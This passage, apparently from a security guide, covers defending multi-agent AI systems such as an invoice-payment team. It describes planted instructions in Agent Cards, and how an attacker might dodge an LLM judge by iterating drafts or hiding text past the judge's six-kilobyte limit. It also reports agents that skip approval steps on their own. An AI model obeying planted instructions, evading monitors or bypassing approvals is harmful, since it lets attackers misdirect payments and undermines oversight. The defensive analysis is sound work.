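As with the skill scanners, most alarms would be false because honest cards greatly outnumber hostile ones. The exact share depends on poorly known numbers. The 1.7% false-alarm rate comes from one card out of 60, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 8.9%. The researchers also ran the judges on all 310 real cards from their scan, and GPT-5.5 did less well on those.

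| Rates used | Hostile cards among 200 | Hostile cards caught | Honest cards flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on altered cards | 2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 on real cards (89.3% detection, 5.0% false alarms) | 2 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on real cards (100% detection, 45.7% false alarms) | 2 | 2.0 | 90 | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 on altered cards | 10 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 75% |

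The real cards are also a weak test of detection, because 27 of the 28 that counted as untrustworthy were only suspicious. Nobody knows what share of the cards a firm would consider are hostile, so the table's figures of two and ten are both invented.

In this example, the false alarms don't matter much, because a person could read five flagged cards in a few minutes and GPT-5.5 took about four seconds to judge each card. A missed card is more worrying. The researchers made all the attacks, none of which adapted to the judge. A real attacker could try drafts on the same commercial model until one passed. SECCARD also shows the judge only the first six kilobytes of a card's text, so an attacker might hide an instruction further down, although the fixed rules look for unusually long descriptions.

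Detection depends heavily on the choice of judge. On a separate set of 260 hostile cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, detection ranged from 25.8% with Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. This set contained no honest cards, so it can't measure false alarms. A firm that replaced the best judge with a cheaper one and still relied on the 97% figure would badly overestimate its protection.

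A card checker adds little for the invoice team because the verifier came through a contract and SECCARD doesn't test how an agent behaves once it starts work.

### Choosing controls

The table compares six kinds of control. The first four make it harder to place a malicious agent in the system or turn an existing one. The last two, narrow permissions and independent checks, limit the damage however the attacker got in.

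| Control | Access it restricts | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of agents, skills and tools | Supply | An approved supplier that lies or suffers a break-in | Staff must vet every addition |
| Verified identity | Impersonation and altered cards | A genuine agent that lies | Staff must manage keys and certificates |
| Fixed versions | Later changes to skills, packages and model files | Hostile content in the approved version, or content it fetches while running | Security fixes arrive later |
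| Restricted prompt editing | Instructions | Text that agents read or remember | Changes take longer |
| Narrow permissions | Actions after any kind of entry | Misuse of the permissions that remain | Some legitimate tasks fail |
| Independent check before irreversible actions | Harm after any kind of entry | A check that relies on the same false information | Delay and staff time |

A list of approved agents works only if the software refuses everything not on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends denying access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. That comparison could find an agent that someone connected without telling anyone.

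Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a scheme for verifying agents' identities on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The platform gives each running program a cryptographic identity, which the program uses to sign its Agent Card. Only a program with the expected identity may serve that card, so an impostor can't pass as the payment agent by copying its card.

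In the scheme's audit mode, the platform records a mismatch but still trusts the card, which helps a firm find configuration mistakes but does not keep an impostor out. In strict mode, the platform marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the program's network traffic. Even strict mode would accept a card that an attacker altered in the system that builds the software, because the program serving it is genuine. Red Hat is exploring a second signature for that case, and says the technology is still in development and not part of a supported product. The deploying firm also couldn't impose the scheme on a verification company that runs its own servers.

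Fixing versions has a similar limit. The firm can keep one reviewed copy of the spreadsheet skill and block updates until someone reads them, but the verification company can change its agent at any time. The firm could instead occasionally send the verifier an account number known to be false. This would expose a careless or broken service, but not one that lies about only one account.

Restricting who can edit prompts is most useful against insiders. The firm could require a second employee to approve each change, including changes to sub-agent files and the files they import. It also needs to stop agents from changing their own instructions or permissions. These rules would be a nuisance for a team that adjusts its prompts every day, so the firm might apply them only to agents whose mistakes could cost money.

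An agent's permissions need to be checked each time it uses them. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent checks its authorisation only at startup. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use the old approval to reach account functions and move on to agents that handle refunds. Checking every request would stop the attacker from relying on the old approval, and separating the agents would limit how far the attacker could get. Neither control would stop the payment checker from queuing a false payment, because it is meant to queue payments.

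### Checks before an action takes effect

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of one kind of independent check. The system it describes, FORGE, sits outside the agents. FORGE records which messages and documents could have influenced each action, tests the action against written rules and blocks any action that breaks one. The model doesn't need to recognise an attack, because the rules apply whatever it decides.

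A rule for the invoice team might be

$$\text{Block}(p) \leftarrow \text{Release}(p) \land \text{NewAccount}(p) \land \lnot\,\text{PhoneConfirmed}(p).$$

The software blocks the release of payment $p$ if the bank account is new and finance staff have not recorded a phone confirmation. A hostile verifier can't get around this rule by sounding convincing. But the rule is useless if an agent can record the confirmation itself.

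Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE's rules on AgentDojo, the public test of planted instructions, using a single GPT-4o agent and repeating the user's request after each set of tool results. Adding the rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. The agent also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks, falling from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent then completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.

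That drawback may be smaller when the rules cover one well-defined action. The researchers also tested a team of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. One rule required approval before an agent could query a US government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs, and with it they made none. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE, but FORGE raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The test had no attacker, so it shows that the rule stops agents that skip the approval step on their own, but not how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

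Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that its rules permit or actions that bypass the software it monitors. FORGE also didn't control the agent's final written answer, which accounts for the attacks that still had their intended effect. This matters for the verifier because its only contribution is a written answer. Rules can require more evidence before a payment, but they can't establish whether the verifier's answer is true.

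A person can also provide the check. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists ways this fails. An approval screen may describe an action as "update customer record" when it will change a live database directly, or show what one agent intends to do but not what other agents will do as a result. Reviewers who receive too many requests start approving them unread. Some systems approve requests automatically after a time limit, so an attacker could submit one on a Friday and have it approved before anyone returns on Monday. These examples come from a threat list drafted with generative AI and reviewed by a specialist, not from reported attacks. A firm can easily check its own system for each one.

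The closed invoice team should probably start with the protected register and the program that compares the bank file with the approved queue. The open team also needs the phone confirmation, and should run a fixed version of the skill on a machine with no payment passwords. Stronger identity checks can wait, since the firm already knows which company it is calling and the main worry is the content of the messages that company's agent sends.

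The firm could also use fewer agents. An ordinary program can compare an account number with a register, and a hidden instruction can't make it skip the comparison. The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further and says that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the invoice team. The same document also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so the Centre evidently expects some organisations to take on more risk. A reasonable compromise would let agents read invoices and prepare payments, while ordinary software and a person control whether the money is sent.

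### Common errors

A firm that meets every item in one security framework may still miss the route that matters to it, and assuming otherwise is a common mistake. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and the best, from OWASP, covered 65.3%. They also report that no framework covers the majority of any single category. That is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% figure unless the two measures differ, but both results show gaps in every framework.

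An assessor can also confuse the grade of evidence for an attack route with the size of the risk. Real attackers may have used a technique, but only against targets very different from the deployment being assessed. An employee with editing rights could change a payment agent's prompt tomorrow, regardless of the evidence grade for that route.

Some assessments stop at the first agent an attacker can reach. In the closed team, this makes the document reader look like the main problem and misses the script that writes the bank file. Other assessments record what agents are supposed to do but never test it. An assessor can test this by asking the coding agent to open the payment queue and checking whether the software refuses.

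Controls can also give an attacker new ways in. A monitoring agent that reads every message is exposed to every instruction planted in those messages, and if it can pause payments or edit memory, an attacker who takes control of it gains those powers. The firm should list it in the inventory like any other agent and record who can change it and who acts on its alarms.
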